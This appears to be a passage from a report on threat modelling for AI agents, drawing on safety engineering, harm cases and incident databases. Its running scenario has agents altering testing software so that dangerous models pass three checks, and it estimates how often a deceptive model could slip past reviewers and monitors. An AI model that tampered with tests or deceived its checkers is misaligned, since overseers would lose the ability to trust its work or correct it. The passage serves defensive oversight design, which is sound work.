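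AI models have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models often failed on the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Extra versions can still be worth having, but some shared faults come from an ambiguous or incomplete specification, and adding programmers who work from the same document will not remove those. The company's account likewise causes shared faults in its three checks.

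Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI models safe. They compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability. They found that three of the methods share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Companies can cheaply add all three to current models. The comparison is an exploratory judgement, not a measurement, and the paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether one of the other methods is vulnerable to deception.

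### What the harm record adds at each step

The five-step chain from the start of this report fits the scenario. The harm cases add a question at every step:

| Step | Question | Evidence to collect | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard:** agents can change the testing software | What did the people who approved this not know? | Every permission and exception, with its date and owner | Make permissions expire unless a named person renews them |
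| **Event:** a change makes dangerous models look safe | How many later decisions will repeat the mistake? | A count of the tests and models that depend on the software | Try each change on a few tests first |
| **Missed detection:** all three checks pass the change | Which checks get their information from the same place? | Each check's sources, and its results on planted faults | Give the outside evaluator direct access to the original records |
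| **Blocked correction:** someone notices, but the work goes on | Can the people who see the fault stop it? | The time from first warning to a stop, in drills and real incidents | Name someone who can pause the work, with a deadline for answering warnings |
| **Harm:** thousands of customers use the dangerous model | Who suffers first, and who hears from them? | Complaints from all customers, collected in one place | Release the model in stages, with a public way to report harm |

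The first question comes from Robodebt, whose Cabinet submission left out income averaging. The second comes from Michigan, where one bad rule produced tens of thousands of fraud findings. The fourth row requires a deadline because Dutch officials had a memo recommending compensation more than two years before the repayment rule changed.

Carlucci and colleagues found gaps at several of these steps in the documents AI companies publish. These documents name someone who can expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. A company may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot tell. The companies also describe monitoring after an agent's session has ended, so a warning may arrive when the change is already in use.

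Their most useful addition to the harm cases is a common cause of failure that involves no dishonesty. The same policies set the agents' permissions, the monitor's thresholds and the reviewers' instructions. Over several months, staff may delete alerts that never seem to catch anything, grant a few more exceptions, and leave the review rules alone while the number of changes doubles. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every check. Reviewers also tend to read an agent's explanation alongside its code, which can lead even a careful reviewer to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Withholding the explanation until the reviewer has formed a view might help.

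To find out whether this is happening, Carlucci and colleagues would collect figures over time:

- how much of the agents' activity the monitor covers
- how long people take to act on an alert
- how many changes arrive for each reviewer
- how many exceptions are in force, and how old they are

They suggest publishing totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. They have not confirmed that any of these problems occurs. They worked from descriptions of how the checks should operate, and their analysis of gradual drift assumes no agent is deliberately trying to evade the checks.

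### Methods from safety engineering

Two established methods could help a company fill in the table. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts divide a system or process into parts and identify how each could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60. If its detection depends on a wrong account and the last score should be 9, the total should be 180. Because analysts consider failures one at a time, they could easily give three checks good detection scores without noticing what the checks have in common.

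System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid. Analysts map who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask how each action could be dangerous if taken wrongly, too late or not at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every part of the control loop works properly. For example, a correct order to stop an agent may arrive after the damage is done.

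*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2023) applies both methods to software that generates images for artists. FMEA identified 22 possible failures in preparing the training data alone. One that had received little attention was that a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalized communities. STPA also identified a problem that no test of the model would have revealed, in which the people responsible for ethics send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Each analysis took the lead author only 10 to 12 hours. However, the paper covers a single product, and none of its authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

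Even so, companies may be slow to adopt these methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), 30 practitioners from six companies gave their first impressions. They liked the structure, but said that product teams are rewarded for launching products and that the people who assess a risk may have no power to act on it. One practitioner could not tell whether some risks were 10% or 90% likely, and a score that multiplies such guesses can look much more certain than it is.

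Chin avoids that problem by assigning no probabilities. The paper traces pathways for six catastrophic risks and pairs each with a historical precedent. The 1973 military coup in Chile is the precedent for a sudden loss of control, and the Flash Crash of 2010 is the precedent for a gradual one. In the Flash Crash, leading US share indices fell and rebounded within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. These events make the pathways easier to imagine, but a coup is of little use for understanding how a company's reviewers and evaluators might fail. The harm cases are better precedents for those middle steps.

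### Asking the people affected

Designers can also leave out threats that are obvious to other people. In participatory threat modelling, researchers ask people at risk what threatens them and what would help. *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You* (Slupska, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports on five workshops with 32 migrant domestic workers in the UK. The workers named government surveillance first, then scams and harassment, and then monitoring by their employers. Security research had mostly ignored domestic workers or treated them as bystanders, and sometimes as threats. Two organisations that represent domestic workers took part in the research, according to King's College London's *Data privacy concerns of migrant domestic workers* (2022).

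An AI company could do the same with the reviewers who read its agents' changes, and with nurses or benefit claimants whose institutions will use its models. Reviewers might say they approve most changes unread on Fridays. Claimants could explain why they would never use an online complaint form. Neither group is likely to know about a hidden fault in the testing software, so this method is better for finding early harm and obstacles to correction than for finding technical hazards.

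The way researchers run a workshop can influence the answers. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), which used the method with young Chinese women living alone, acknowledges that the method can prime participants to think of certain threats. Answers also go out of date. In *Security Through Care*, Slupska (2021) adapts a standard list of threat-modelling questions to abuse by intimate partners. To answer the last question, whether the analysis was any good, she proposes continuing to monitor products for abuse after release and comparing what happens with what the designers predicted.

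### What incident databases can count

Workshops collect what people expect to go wrong, while incident databases collect what did. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. They gave each incident one main cause:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
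| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The boundaries between these causes are debatable. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues count this as a technical failure, although the lack of a human check before an armed response also contributed. The 779 deployment cases include 146 of overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, and one could blame some of these on the product. Moving all 146 to the technical group would leave 633 deployment cases and 342 technical ones, so deployment would still be the largest category. Two coders agreed only moderately about causes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

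How incidents become public is a bigger difficulty. The databases rely on voluntary reports, mostly in English, and a shocking event is more likely to reach them than a slow or private harm. Outsiders can often see that a school used a product badly, but seldom why a model failed. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) had experts label 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and just over half of the labels were "potential" rather than certain. Collections like the one on children may therefore undercount technical causes.

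Incident databases also lack a count of the times people used AI without harm. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled the AI Incident Database partly on aviation, where investigators record near misses such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and calculating that figure requires knowing how many miles passengers flew. If reported AI incidents doubled while use of AI grew fourfold, the number of incidents per use would halve, but the database would show only the doubling.

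The 59% is therefore a good reason to look for organisational failures when building a threat model, but it is not the probability of such a failure. A company could get closer to that probability by logging every change its agents made and every fault that one check missed and another caught. It could then divide the number of these near misses by the total number of changes.

### Numbers that must come from elsewhere

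Three quantities in a catastrophic threat model cannot be estimated from harm cases. Two of these are the capability at which danger begins and the chance that harm is irreversible. The software in harm cases was mostly simple and people could always stop it, so the cases provide no evidence about either. A company has to estimate these quantities from tests of its own models and from studies of the systems those models will control.

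The third is the probability that a model deceives the people checking it. Carlucci and colleagues note that catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no past rate to use, and that tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to provide reliable figures.

A company can still calculate how much this unknown matters. Suppose all three checks always miss a deceptive model's faults, and the earlier figures apply otherwise. If models deceive in 1% of cases, the checks miss 20.9% of faults, and removing the shared wrong account would cut that to 1.1%. If models deceive in half of all cases, removing it would only cut the misses from 60% to 50%.
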